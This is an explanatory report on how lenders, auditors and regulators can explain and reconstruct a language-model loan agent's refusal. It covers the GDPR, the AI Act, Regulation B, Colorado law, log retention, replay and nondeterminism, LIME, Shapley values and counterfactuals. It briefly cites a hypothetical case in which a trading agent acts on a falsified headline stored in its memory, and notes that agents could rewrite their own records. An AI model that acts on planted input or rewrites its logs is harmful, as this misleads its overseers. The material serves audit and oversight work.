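The annex's item on "parameters" is best read as a request to say which kinds of information and which settings matter, for example that contract length counts and that the limit is 45. The item appears in a list of design specifications, next to what the system optimises for. Engineers also use "parameters" for a model's weights, but if the annex meant weights, the provider of a large language model would have to state the relevance of billions of numbers, which no provider could do.

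As the provider of its own loan agent, the lender has to write this documentation. It also has to describe any ready-made models it used and how it integrated or modified them. The company that trained the language model has much of that knowledge. Under Article 25(4), in its 2026 version, the lender and its supplier have to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the lender needs to comply. The agreement must follow "the generally acknowledged state of the art", so the lender can hardly use it to demand an explanation of the model's computation that nobody yet knows how to give.

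A lender might also turn a general-purpose AI system into a credit system, which would make the lender the provider of a new high-risk system. The original provider would then normally have to give the lender documentation, known limitations and access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The lender should therefore check the original provider's terms for this restriction before building anything.

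The 2026 amendments don't change Annex IV's requirements on explanation, but they let more firms present the information in a simplified form. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, these firms now include companies with fewer than 750 employees and an annual turnover of up to 150 million euros. Annex IV applies through Article 11, which is in the postponed part of the Act, so these duties start on 2 December 2027 for the loan agent.

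### Specific reasons in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B, gave refused credit applicants in the United States the right to a statement of reasons decades before anyone used language models to assess loans. A lender must generally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must either give the reasons in that notice or tell the applicant that they can ask for them.

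A lender must give the specific, principal reasons for its decision. It may not simply write that the applicant failed to reach the required score or did not meet its internal standards. "Your rating was 60 and our limit is 45" would therefore be an unlawful answer, even if true.

Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons must relate to the factors that the lender actually considered. The lender must disclose a principal reason even if it would look odd to the applicant, as the age of a car might. Giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" without adding that it was too short.

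Choosing the principal reasons is less obvious than it sounds, even for a scorecard. The commentary accepts two comparisons. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. The factors with the largest differences are the principal reasons. Here are both methods for the applicant's points on the invented scorecard, with invented averages:

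| Factor | Applicant | Average, just passed | Difference | Average, all applicants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short contract | 19 | 7.6 | 11.4 | 7.6 | 11.4 |
| Missed payment | 15 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 13.5 |
| Size of loan | 16 | 12.8 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 12.0 |

The short contract is by far the most important reason for the refusal when the applicant is compared with people who narrowly passed, but the least important when compared with everyone who applied. Both answers are lawful. The lender can avoid the problem by listing every factor when there are only three, but with 30 factors and room for four reasons, which reasons the applicant sees could depend on the comparison chosen.

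A language model has no points to compare, so the lender would need another way to find the principal reasons. In a May 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency in charge of Regulation B, wrote that lenders may not use complex algorithms if this leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. Some lenders use separate methods to work out a model's reasons after it has made a decision. The bureau warned that lenders must be able to validate the accuracy of these methods, and that this may not be possible for models that are hard to interpret.

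A second circular, in September 2023, dealt with the bureau's sample form, which lists common reasons as checkboxes. A lender must not tick the closest box if the real reason is more specific or missing from the list. For example, if an algorithm refused someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason.

In May 2025 the bureau withdrew both circulars, along with dozens of other guidance documents. This removed its most direct statements about AI and credit, which clearly warned lenders that an unreadable model is no defence and gave applicants something convenient to cite against them. The withdrawal did not change the Act, Regulation B or the official commentary, so lenders still have to give specific reasons that relate to the factors they actually considered.

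Regulation B requires less explanation of the process than European law does, but it is more definite about the result. The applicant learns up to about four factors, and not necessarily how they counted, but the lender can't satisfy the rule with a general description of its system.

### Colorado's law on automated decisions

The federal duty covers credit. Colorado has passed a broader law, SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 and replaces a 2024 AI law that the state had postponed. The new law covers automated systems that materially influence important decisions about people, in fields such as lending, employment, housing and insurance.

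After an adverse decision, the deployer must describe in plain language what it decided and what role the system played. People can also ask for a human review and to have wrong personal data corrected. The law leaves the details to rules from the state's attorney general, which will largely determine how much a notice must contain.

The duty to describe the system's role resembles Article 86 of the AI Act. Under it, the loan applicant would learn that an AI agent had produced the rating and that the rating had led to the refusal. But without the reasons Regulation B requires, the applicant might still not learn that the short contract was the problem.

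### What bank supervisors expect

Bank supervisors usually treat explanation as a matter of risk management. Even if no applicant has complained, they want evidence that a bank understands its models well enough to control them, because a bad model can lose the bank money on thousands of loans.

In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance that remained the main text in the United States for 15 years. They asked banks to have independent, competent people challenge each model's design, assumptions and results, and to document each model well enough for someone unfamiliar with it to understand how it works, its limitations and its key assumptions.

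In April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced this with new guidance that gives banks more discretion. It excludes generative AI (which includes language models) and AI agents, on the ground that both are new and changing quickly. The guidance therefore covers a bank's conventional scorecard but not the loan agent. The bank is still responsible for running its business soundly, and a supervisor can still ask how it controls the agent, but no detailed federal text sets out what a good answer would contain.

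Canada's Guideline E-23, from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, explicitly includes AI models and takes effect on 1 May 2027 for banks, insurers and other federally regulated financial institutions. An institution has to keep an inventory of its models, rate the risk of each one, and manage it from proposal to retirement. Higher-risk models need closer review and fuller documentation. How well people can explain a model's results is one factor to consider.

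E-23 makes the firm answerable to its supervisor but gives a refused applicant no rights. Under E-23, the manager in the loan case would need to be ready to explain, before the first application arrives, why the firm chose a language model for this task, who tested it, what they found, and what the firm does when the model is wrong.

### Does any rule require the mechanism?

None of these rules requires a firm to explain the computation inside the model that led to a decision. The Court of Justice's phrase "actually applied" comes close to requiring this, but the Court accepts that a counterfactual may be enough, and a lender can find one without examining the model's internals. Annex IV requires a description of the general logic of the algorithms, and a provider can describe how a transformer turns text into probabilities without knowing why it gave this applicant a 60.

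Some authorities can demand access to a model even where the firm does not have to explain its outputs. In Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the amended Act, Article 92(3) lets the European Commission request access to a general-purpose AI model, including its source code, to check whether the provider complies with the Act or to investigate risks that affect the EU as a whole. The Commission's experts could then study the model, but the article does not oblige the provider to tell them how it reached a particular output.

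The table sets out what each rule requires.

| Rule | Who receives the explanation | About what | In what detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The person affected; an authority or court where the firm claims trade secrecy | One automated decision | The procedure and principles actually applied, in a concise and intelligible form |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | The consumer | One credit assessment that involves automated processing | The logic and risks of the processing, and its effects on the decision |
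| AI Act, Article 86 | The person affected | One decision on the basis of a high-risk system's output | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| AI Act, Annex IV | National authorities and notified bodies | The system as a whole | General logic, design choices, relevance of parameters, test results |
| Regulation B (US) | The refused applicant | One adverse credit decision | The specific principal reasons, usually no more than four |
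| SB 26-189 (Colorado) | The person affected | One adverse decision that a system materially influenced | A plain description of the decision and the system's role |
| Model-risk guidance of 2026 (US) | The bank's own reviewers and its supervisors | Each model, except generative AI and agents | Enough to judge the model's soundness and limits |
| Guideline E-23 (Canada) | The supervisor | Each model, including AI, throughout its use | Documentation and review in proportion to the risk |

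## What can be reconstructed from the records?

The lender can tell the auditor a good deal about the refusal without interpreting the model's weights, as long as it kept records when it made the decision. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* proposes testing whether a reviewer can reconstruct a single decision from the records alone, including its inputs, the context the agent retrieved, its tool calls, its output and any human actions.

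The survey applied a five-element version of this test to published research on trading agents. The most complete study recorded three of the five elements. Researchers often kept the agent's written reasoning, which is easy to capture, but seldom kept approvals or records from outside the system, which an auditor needs most. A bank's working systems may keep more complete records than these research prototypes.

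### The decision record, item by item

For the refused loan, a full decision record would have at least eight parts. The details in this table are invented.

| Item | In the loan case | What the auditor can't establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The provider's release of 14 January | Whether the model that the lender tested is the one that rated this applicant |
| Instructions | Version 12, which tells the agent to consider income, debts and length of contract | Whether the agent looked at contract length because the lender told it to |
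| Retrieved documents | Copies of three bank statements and the employer's letter | Whether the papers belonged to this applicant, and what they contained on 3 March |
| Tool calls and replies | A search by name that found two customers, and a request for the first one's statements | How the agent came to have these papers and no others |
| Settings | Random choice of tokens switched on | Whether chance could have affected the rating |
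| Threshold | Refuse above 45, in force since 1 February | Whether a rating of 60 meant a refusal on that day |
| Later processing | Software that copies the number out of the agent's answer and sends the letter | Whether the software passed on the rating correctly |
| Human approvals | None, because only loans above 20,000 euros go to a loan officer | Whether anyone reviewed the refusal, and who answers for it |

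Companies often log only the inputs and outputs of an AI service, according to *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (Jankov and Piernot, 2026). Such logs lack the first three items in the table, as well as the settings, the threshold and the later processing.

The lender should keep copies of the documents rather than links, because a link may lead to a different document by the time of the audit. If the employer sends a corrected letter in April and it replaces the old one in the lender's files, the auditor will find a refusal next to a letter that supports approval. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a work on running agents that write software, notes that documents and tool replies can be large, sensitive or liable to change, so a firm has to balance reproducibility against confidentiality, storage costs and its retention duties. To save storage, the lender can instead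 keep a digest, a short code that software computes from a file's contents. A matching digest shows that a letter is the one the agent read, but nobody can recover a lost letter from it.

The same work separates observations from interpretations. The bank's reply to the agent's request is an observation, while the agent's note that the applicant has "unstable employment" is an interpretation. The record should label the note as the agent's, or an auditor may think the employer wrote it.

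A log that hides retries can also mislead an auditor. Suppose the agent first returned a rating of 42, the connection failed, and the software retried the request and got 60. The auditor would see only the 60 and never learn that the first run would have approved the loan. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns against log viewers that hide such retries, since they may remove the evidence in dispute.

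Approvals tend to end up in emails. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends recording them with the technical data, along with their reasons and scope. For a lender whose officers sign each refusal, these records could determine which law applies. Under *SCHUFA*, a rating can count as an automated decision if its users rely on it heavily. A signature reveals little about how heavily an officer relied on the rating, but records of how often officers overrule the agent would help a court judge this.

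The records also have to be safe from tampering. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* treats any record that an agent can rewrite as the agent's own account, however detailed it is. A US rule cited in the survey requires securities brokers to keep electronic records on storage that nobody can overwrite, or to keep an audit trail from which they can recreate altered or deleted originals. An auditor can also compare the lender's copies with the originals at the bank and the employer, which neither the agent nor the lender controls.

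### One refusal, many model calls

The agent calls the model several times before it produces a rating. Each time it acts on the answer and adds the result to the file. For this applicant, the calls might go like this:

1. The model reads the application and requests the bank statements.
2. It reads the statements and requests the employer's letter.
3. It reads the letter and writes a note: "contract ends in four months".
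4. It combines its notes into an assessment.
5. It reads the assessment and returns 60.

Suppose the letter gave a date in June of the following year, and the model got the year wrong in the third call. The contract would actually have 16 months left. If the last two calls receive only the notes, nothing in their input reveals the mistake. An auditor who checks only the fifth call will find a rating that fits the assessment.

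A mistake can affect more decisions if an agent keeps memory between tasks. The survey of trading agents describes a hypothetical case in which an agent reads a falsified headline on day 1, stores the belief that a company's outlook is positive, buys its shares on days 3 and 5, and has made a loss by day 9. A reviewer has to trace the loss back to the headline, then find every order that relied on it. The lender would likewise have to find every affected decision if its agent had also misread the year in other applicants' letters.

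The log therefore needs a separate entry for each call and each tool reply. Even then, finding the decisive step is hard. On Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs by teams of agents, the best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5 per cent of cases but the decisive step in only 14.2 per cent, according to the survey. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) points out that reviewers with detailed logs must still work out which steps mattered for a particular conclusion. It presents software, demonstrated on data analysis and programming, that turns the log of an agent's session into a graph linking claims to the evidence for them. For the loan, such a graph would link "contract ends in four months" to the letter, where the auditor could easily check the year.

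### Who holds the evidence?

The lender may not have all these records. Suppose its agent runs on a software supplier's platform, and a cloud company hosts the language model. The evidence might then be split like this:

| Firm | Evidence it probably holds |
|---|---|
| Lender (deployer) | The application, the limit of 45, approvals, the refusal letter |
| Software supplier | Tool calls and replies, retries, any instructions the platform adds by itself |
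| Cloud host | The hardware and software that processed the request, and how busy they were |
| Model provider | The weights, the exact version, the dates and contents of updates |

The applicant's rights are mainly against the lender, which holds only the first row. According to Jankov and Piernot, the organisation that has to explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) uses the term "distributed causation" for situations where no single actor controls every link in the chain. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the think tank CERRE, adds that real supply chains are often far more complex and changeable than the roles the AI Act defines.

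The Act's main remedy is the written agreement that Article 25(4) requires between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers. In 2026, the European Union made breaches of Article 25(4) subject to fines. But the article leaves the parties to specify what the supplier must hand over. The lender should ask for notice of every model update, a version number with every answer, and a promise to keep logs for as long as the lender needs them.

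An organization can rely less on its suppliers by storing the exact text it sends to the model and the exact text it gets back. It would still need the provider to confirm which version of the model was running.

### How long must firms keep logs?

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be technically capable of recording events automatically over their lifetime. *Article 19* (activeMind.legal) requires providers to keep these logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. *Article 26* (European Commission) sets the same minimum for deployers. Other EU or national law, especially on data protection, can change the period. Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance must keep the logs with the documentation that financial services law already requires.

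The lender built its own agent, so it has both the provider's and the deployer's duties, which apply only to logs under its control. The company that trained the language model isn't the provider of the credit system, so these articles don't require it to keep any records about the lender's requests.

The required content of the logs is less clear than the retention period. *Article 12*, as reproduced with its new dates on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives a detailed minimum list only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. That list includes the time of each use and the people who verified the result. For other systems, the logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by the provider and the deployer. The article does not mention explaining a decision to the person affected. A lender could argue that a log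 of errors and version changes is enough. An authority could reply that Article 12 also requires traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system", so a system for refusing loans must be traceable loan by loan. The authority has the better argument, but the text does not settle the question.

The EU has postponed all three articles until 2 December 2027 for systems like the loan agent. The GDPR already requires the lender to explain automated refusals, so the lender needs the records before the AI Act obliges it to keep any.

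Legal disputes can also last much longer than six months. CK won her first ruling against Dun & Bradstreet Austria in October 2019, and the Court of Justice gave its judgment in February 2025. A firm that had deleted its logs after six months could not have used them to explain its decision to the court.

A retention policy doesn't guarantee that a decision's records can be retrieved. According to an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, most mid-sized companies have such policies but often can't prove that the policies cover a particular AI system, or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs. An auditor can test this by picking one refusal from last year and asking for its full record.

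### Running the decision again

With a good record, the lender can replay the decision as well as read what happened. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) defines replay as running a decision again under a stated configuration and comparing the result with the stored records. To do this, the lender needs the same model version, instructions and settings, along with the documents and tool replies from 3 March.

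If asked months later why it refused the loan, the agent would write a new account of the decision rather than make the decision again.

The stored replies matter because the data can change after the decision. If the agent fetches the bank statements again in June, it will get the statements for March, April and May, and a lower rating might mean only that the applicant has paid off a debt. *Replayable Financial Agents* points out that a replay with live tools answers a different question from a replay with stored replies. With stored replies, however, the agent may ask for a document that it did not request in March, and the record will contain no reply to give it.

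The lender also has to decide what counts as the same result. The paper compares the final decision, the set of tools the agent used, and the order in which it used them. Two replays might both refuse the loan although only one fetched the employer's letter. An auditor would want to know how the other reached a refusal without it.

### Why can a replay give a different result?

Replaying an input through one of the most capable models often produces a different decision. *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, citing *Replayable Financial Agents*, reports that leading models repeated their decisions on identical inputs only 50 to 96 per cent of the time. Some small models were almost perfectly repeatable but were right in only 20 to 42 per cent of cases, so repeatability alone is a poor reason to choose a model.

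Random sampling is the most obvious reason a model can give different answers to the same input. The lender can switch it off by setting the temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero, but the answers usually still vary.

The remaining variation comes from rounding. Computers store most of a model's numbers with limited precision, so the order of an addition can change its result. Take a computer that keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4:

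(1,230 + 4) + 4 = 1,230 + 4 = 1,230

1,230 + (4 + 4) = 1,230 + 8 = 1,240

In the first line, each 4 is rounded away. In the second, the two 4s are added first, and their sum, 8, is large enough to round the total up to 1,240.

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) finds that batching is the main reason the order of additions changes from run to run. To save time, a server processes requests from several customers together, and the size of this batch affects how the software divides up its sums. The applicant's rating can therefore depend, very slightly, on how many other customers were using the server at that moment. A common alternative explanation is that processor cores working in parallel finish at unpredictable times. But when the company, an AI developer, repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times on the same graphics processor, it got exactly the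 same numbers each time.

Such tiny differences matter only when two tokens are almost equally likely, but once the software picks a different token, everything after it can change.

The company tested how often this happens by giving Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model wrote 1,000 tokens each time. It produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's birthplace. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

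The company then replaced the server's calculation routines with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 texts then came out identical. The fix slowed the server. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds on the standard software and 42 seconds on the faster of two versions with the fix.

The experiment measured differences in wording, which can occur without changing the decision. Both versions of Feynman's birthplace are correct, for example, because Queens is part of New York City. A loan agent's decisions should vary much less than its wording. But the agent writes notes before it gives a rating, and a different note can lead to a different rating. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that when models reason in writing before they answer, small rounding differences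 in early tokens can change the chain of thought and affect accuracy. The number and type of graphics processors also changed the answers, so a lender that replays a decision on newer hardware may get a different result even at temperature zero.

Updates are harder to deal with than rounding. Providers sometimes change a hosted model without notice, so the version the lender tested may not be the one that rated the applicant. They also retire old versions, and then nobody outside the provider can replay the decision. The lender could only test a successor, which is a different model. A lender that runs a model with public weights on its own computers can avoid both problems by keeping a copy of the weights.

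When a replay produces a different decision from the original, the auditor can't tell from the result alone whether the cause is chance, a new model version or a changed input. A record of the version, settings and inputs lets the auditor rule out some of these causes.

### 83 refusals in 100 replays

A single replay can mislead, so the lender should run many. Suppose it replays the applicant's file 100 times with the original model version, instructions, settings and frozen documents, and the agent's rating leads to a refusal 83 times.

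If the lender ran another 100 replays, it would probably get a slightly different number. A 95 per cent confidence interval shows how far the true rate could plausibly be from 83 per cent. A standard formula for it, the Wilson interval, is:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the share of refusals (0.83), *n* is the number of replays (100), and *z* is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. The interval is (0.849 ± 0.076) ÷ 1.038, or about 74 to 89 per cent. With 400 replays and the same share of refusals, it would narrow to about 79 to 86 per cent.

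The replays show the auditor how stable the decision was. The refusal was the likely result for this file, but 17 of the 100 replays approved the loan on exactly the same evidence. A scorecard would give the same result every time. The lender might reasonably decide that a loan officer should review any file on which the replays disagree this much.

The replays do not show why the agent refused. If the agent had fetched another person's bank statements, every replay would use the same wrong statements, and 83 refusals would look just as convincing. Even 100 refusals out of 100 would show only that the system is consistent. The interval also covers only chance variation between runs. If the provider had updated the model between March and the audit, the 83 per cent would describe the new model and tell the auditor little about the one that made the decision.

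### Does reconstruction satisfy the law?

In *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a review of research on agents, Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) expect firms that use multi-step agents to meet their legal duties mainly by reconstructing what the agent received, what it did, who approved it and how it ended. They think firms are less likely to do so by presenting the model's chain of thought as the explanation. They point out that lawmakers largely wrote the rules for systems and decisions, not for readable transcripts of an agent's reasoning.

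A firm can build such records today with ordinary software, and an auditor can check them without trusting the agent. They also cover a large part of the legal requirements. The lender could use them to tell the applicant what role the agent played, as Article 86 of the AI Act requires, and which personal data it used, as the GDPR requires. An auditor could find errors such as the wrong customer's statements or the misread year from the records alone, and the lender can correct these errors.

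Records of authorisation are especially practical. The survey of trading agents describes a design in which software checks each order against fixed rules and issues a one-time token, so that a reviewer can later confirm who or what allowed the order. In tests, the design blocked all 36 attempts at unauthorised actions and let through all 8 valid orders. However, it does not record the reasoning behind an order.

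The whole decision record also shows what information the agent received, but not which facts affected the decision. Regulation B requires the principal reasons for a refusal. The record of this refusal contains the letter, three months of bank statements and the application, with perhaps several hundred facts among them. It shows that the agent received the contract's end date, but not whether that date made any difference. To find out, the lender has to change the date and run the decision again, which it can do only if it kept everything else used in the original decision.

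## What can be learned by changing the inputs?

Many methods for explaining a single decision change the inputs and run the model again, so the examiner never has to look at the weights. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, list the common forms of explanation, which include simple stand-ins for the model, attributions and counterfactual explanations. An attribution gives each input factor, such as income, a score for how much it contributed to one output.

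### Eight versions of one application

Consider a second invented applicant, whom the lender also refused with a rating of 60. Her file contains three unfavourable facts:

- A: her income is low
- B: she has been in her job for less than a year
- C: she missed a payment

The auditor prepares eight versions of the file, one for every combination of these facts. When a version leaves out a fact, the auditor replaces it with a favourable one (a good income, five years in the job or a clean payment record). The agent's rating varies from run to run, so the lender runs each version 100 times with stored documents and takes the mean rating.

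| Unfavourable facts in the file | Mean rating | Decision at the limit of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | Approve |
| A | 20 | Approve |
| B | 15 | Approve |
| C | 30 | Approve |
| A and B | 25 | Approve |
| A and C | 40 | Approve |
| B and C | 50 | Refuse |
| A, B and C | 60 | Refuse |

A missed payment adds 20 points for an applicant who has been in their job for years, but 35 for one who is new to it. A scorecard that gives each factor a fixed number of points can't reproduce this difference. Low income always adds 10 points but never changes the decision, because the lender refuses only applicants who have both a missed payment and a new job.

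### LIME: a small scorecard for similar cases

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, presented LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It produces a small scorecard that behaves like the model for cases close to the one in dispute. The steps are:

1. Make many altered versions of the case by removing facts at random.
2. Run the model on each version and store the output.
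3. Give each version a weight, which is larger the closer the version is to the real case.
4. Find the scorecard that best matches the stored outputs, counting errors on heavily weighted versions the most. The user limits how many facts it may contain, so that people can read it.

In the last step, the software looks for the points that make this sum as small as possible:

Σ weight × (model's output − scorecard's output)²

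The weight is exp(−*D*²/*σ*²), where *D* is the distance between the altered version and the real case, and *σ* sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.

For the loan, let the weight halve with every fact that the auditor takes out. The real file then has a weight of 1, and the file with none of the three facts has a weight of 1/8. The best-fitting scorecard is:

rating ≈ 3.3 + 10 × A + 15 × B + 30 × C

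Each letter stands for 1 if the fact is in the file and 0 if it isn't. The scorecard gives this applicant 58.3, close to her real rating of 60. It is less accurate for the file without any of the facts, where it gives 3.3 instead of 10. The auditor has learned which simple formula comes closest to the model's behaviour around this case. A different choice of weights would have produced different points.

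LIME can reveal that a model relies on a shortcut even when the model does well in tests. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a model to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it was right on 94 per cent of new messages. LIME showed that the model relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism.

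If the model behaves in a complicated way even close to the case, there may be no simple scorecard that fits it. The user can measure how badly the scorecard fits, and an auditor should ask for that figure.

### Shapley values: dividing up 50 points

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a fair way to divide what a group earns among its members. In the loan case, the members are the three facts and the earnings are the 50 points between a rating of 10 and a rating of 60. The auditor adds the facts to the clean file one at a time and notes how far each one raises the rating. The result depends on the order, so the auditor averages each fact's effect over all six orders.

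| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 10 | 5 | 35 |
| A, C, B | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| B, A, C | 10 | 5 | 35 |
| B, C, A | 10 | 5 | 35 |
| C, A, B | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| C, B, A | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Average | 10 | 12.5 | 27.5 |

The averages are the Shapley values, and they add up to exactly 50. The general formula for the Shapley value of a fact *i* is:

φ(*i*) = Σ [|*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! ÷ *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

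Here *n* is the number of facts, *S* is each combination of the facts other than *i* in turn, |*S*| is the number of facts in *S*, and *v* is the mean rating. An exclamation mark after a number means the product of all whole numbers from 1 to that number, so 3! is 6. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the facts in *S* come before *i*. For B, the formula gives 1/3 × 5 + 1/6 × 5 + 1/6 × 20 + 1/3 × 20 = 12.5.

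*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) gives a reason to use Shapley values. Among all methods that give each fact a number of points and add the points up, only Shapley values meet three conditions: the points add up to the model's output, a missing fact gets none, and a fact's points don't fall if it comes to matter more in every combination.

The same paper introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a family of methods for estimating Shapley values for real models. Estimates are necessary because the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of facts, and most models can't handle a case with facts missing. SHAP fills the gaps with values from other cases and averages the outputs. One version, Kernel SHAP, fits a scorecard as LIME does but uses special weights. With all eight versions of the loan file, these weights give exactly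 10, 12.5 and 27.5. With 30 facts, the software could try only a sample of the versions, so its answer would be an estimate.

LIME and the Shapley values differ by 2.5 points for B and for C, and such methods can disagree much more on real models.

The Shapley values also depend on which output is being explained. If the auditor explains the decision instead of the rating, counting a refusal as 1 and an approval as 0, the values are 0 for A and one half each for B and C. A lender that used the values for the rating might tell the applicant that low income was one of the reasons for the refusal, although her income made no difference to the decision at this limit.

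### Counterfactuals: what would have led to approval?

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed counterfactual explanations years before the Court of Justice suggested that one might be enough for CK. Ideally, such an explanation describes the smallest change to the facts that would change the model's result.

For the loan, the auditor takes one fact at a time out of the full file:

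| Change | Mean rating | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| A good income | 50 | Refuse |
| Five years in the job | 40 | Approve |
| No missed payment | 25 | Approve |

The missed payment contributed most to the rating, but the applicant cannot undo it. She can stay in her job, though her short time there contributed less than half as much. Low income and a new job have similar Shapley values, 10 and 12.5, but a higher income would not have got her the loan, while a longer time in the job would have. The auditor can use an attribution to see how much each input contributed to the rating, but the applicant needs the counterfactual to decide what to do next.

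Subtracting the new ratings from 60 gives 10, 20 and 35. These add up to 65, more than the 50 points available, because the 15 extra points that B and C produce together count twice. The lender should therefore not present these differences as shares of the rating.

"Approve" in the table is also based on the mean rating. If single ratings follow a bell curve around the mean, with a standard deviation of 12 points, the agent would still rate the applicant above 45 in about 34 per cent of runs with five years in the job, and in about 5 per cent with a clean payment record. The lender could say that a longer time in the job would probably have led to approval, but could not promise it.

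When facts are amounts rather than yes or no, there are endless possible changes, so Wachter and colleagues let software search for the best one. It looks for an altered case *x*′ that makes this as small as possible:

*λ* × (*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

The first part measures how far the model's output *f*(*x*′) is from the desired output *y*′, and the second measures how far the altered case *x*′ is from the real case *x*. The software raises *λ* until the output is close enough to *y*′.

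To compare changes in euros with changes in months, the authors divide each change by how much that fact typically varies between people. If incomes vary by 500 euros a month and time in the job by three years, a raise of 1,000 euros counts as 2, while eight more months in the job count as only 0.22. This measure also favours changing only a few facts, which makes the answer easier to read.

Their search used a method for training neural networks that needs access to the model's internals. A lender that uses a model through the provider's interface has to try changes to the inputs and compare the outputs.

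The search was tested on a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance test score and race. The first measure of distance produced meaningless values, such as a race of 0.3 when the only valid values were 0 and 1. After this was corrected, the search found changes that would give five students an average predicted grade. These changes included being white for both Black students, while race stayed the same for the three white students. This was good evidence that the network treated students differently by race.

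Race may still have influenced a decision even if a counterfactual leaves race unchanged, because a counterfactual describes only some of the facts on which the decision depends.

Their method also changes facts as if they were independent. The loan applicant might raise her income by changing employers, but her time in the job would then restart from zero. Wachter and colleagues accept this limit, partly because they want people to be able to check their data for errors, and one entry can be wrong while the others are right.

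### Compared with whom?

The Shapley values for the loan compare the applicant with someone who has a good income, five years in the job and a clean record. If the lender instead compares her only with people who are also new in their jobs, every version of the file includes B, so only four ratings remain: 15 with neither A nor C, 25 with A, 50 with C and 60 with both.

| Fact | Compared with a settled applicant | Compared with others new in their jobs |
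|---|---|---|
| A: low income | 10 | 10 |
| B: under a year in the job | 12.5 | 0 |
| C: missed payment | 27.5 | 35 |
| Total | 50 | 45 |

The new job no longer appears among the reasons, although the model, the file and the rating are the same. Both columns are correct. One explains why the rating was 60 rather than 10, and the other why it was 60 rather than 15. Merrick and Taly argue in *The Explanation Game* (2019) that attributions always explain a case in contrast to some reference cases, and that the question should determine which reference cases are used.

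A lender could abuse the choice of reference group by comparing women only with other women, which would give sex a score of zero even if the model marked every woman down. The auditor should ask for the reference group along with the scores, and recalculate the scores with another group where discrimination is a concern. The official commentary on Regulation B leaves American lenders a similar choice when they pick their principal reasons.

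Many tools use the average output of a large group as the reference. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that there may be no case with that output. If half of a lender's applicants had a rating of 10 and the other half had 50, the average would be 30, a rating that nobody received. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) recommends choosing the group to suit the question. If a refused applicant wants to know why others got the loan, the sensible group is approved applicants. It also says that ordinary Shapley values give little guidance on which way to change a fact.

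### Facts that go together

Merrick and Taly also show how a fact that the model ignores can receive a score. In their example, a removal company uses a model that recommends every man and no woman. Of the applicants, 10 per cent are women who are not good at lifting, 40 per cent are men who are not good at lifting, and 50 per cent are men who are. The model's average output is 0.9. Its output for a man who lifts well is 1, so the explanation has to account for a difference of 0.1.

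The original definition of SHAP fills in missing facts using applicants who share the known facts. Since every good lifter in this group is a man, knowing that someone lifts well is enough to predict a score of 1. The method therefore gives 0.05 to sex and 0.05 to lifting, even though the model never used lifting. Kernel SHAP fills in missing facts using all applicants, and gives 0.1 to sex and nothing to lifting. An auditor looking for discrimination needs Kernel SHAP, because the original definition makes a model that uses only sex appear to use lifting too.

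Drawing facts independently can create people who could not exist, such as a 20-year-old applicant who has been in the same job for 15 years. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) favors independent draws for explaining the model itself. For explaining the wider system, where impossible combinations could cause problems, it favors draws that preserve the links between facts.

### When the input is a letter

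Each column in a table is a factor, but an employer's letter could be divided into words, sentences or paragraphs, and the choice affects the answer.

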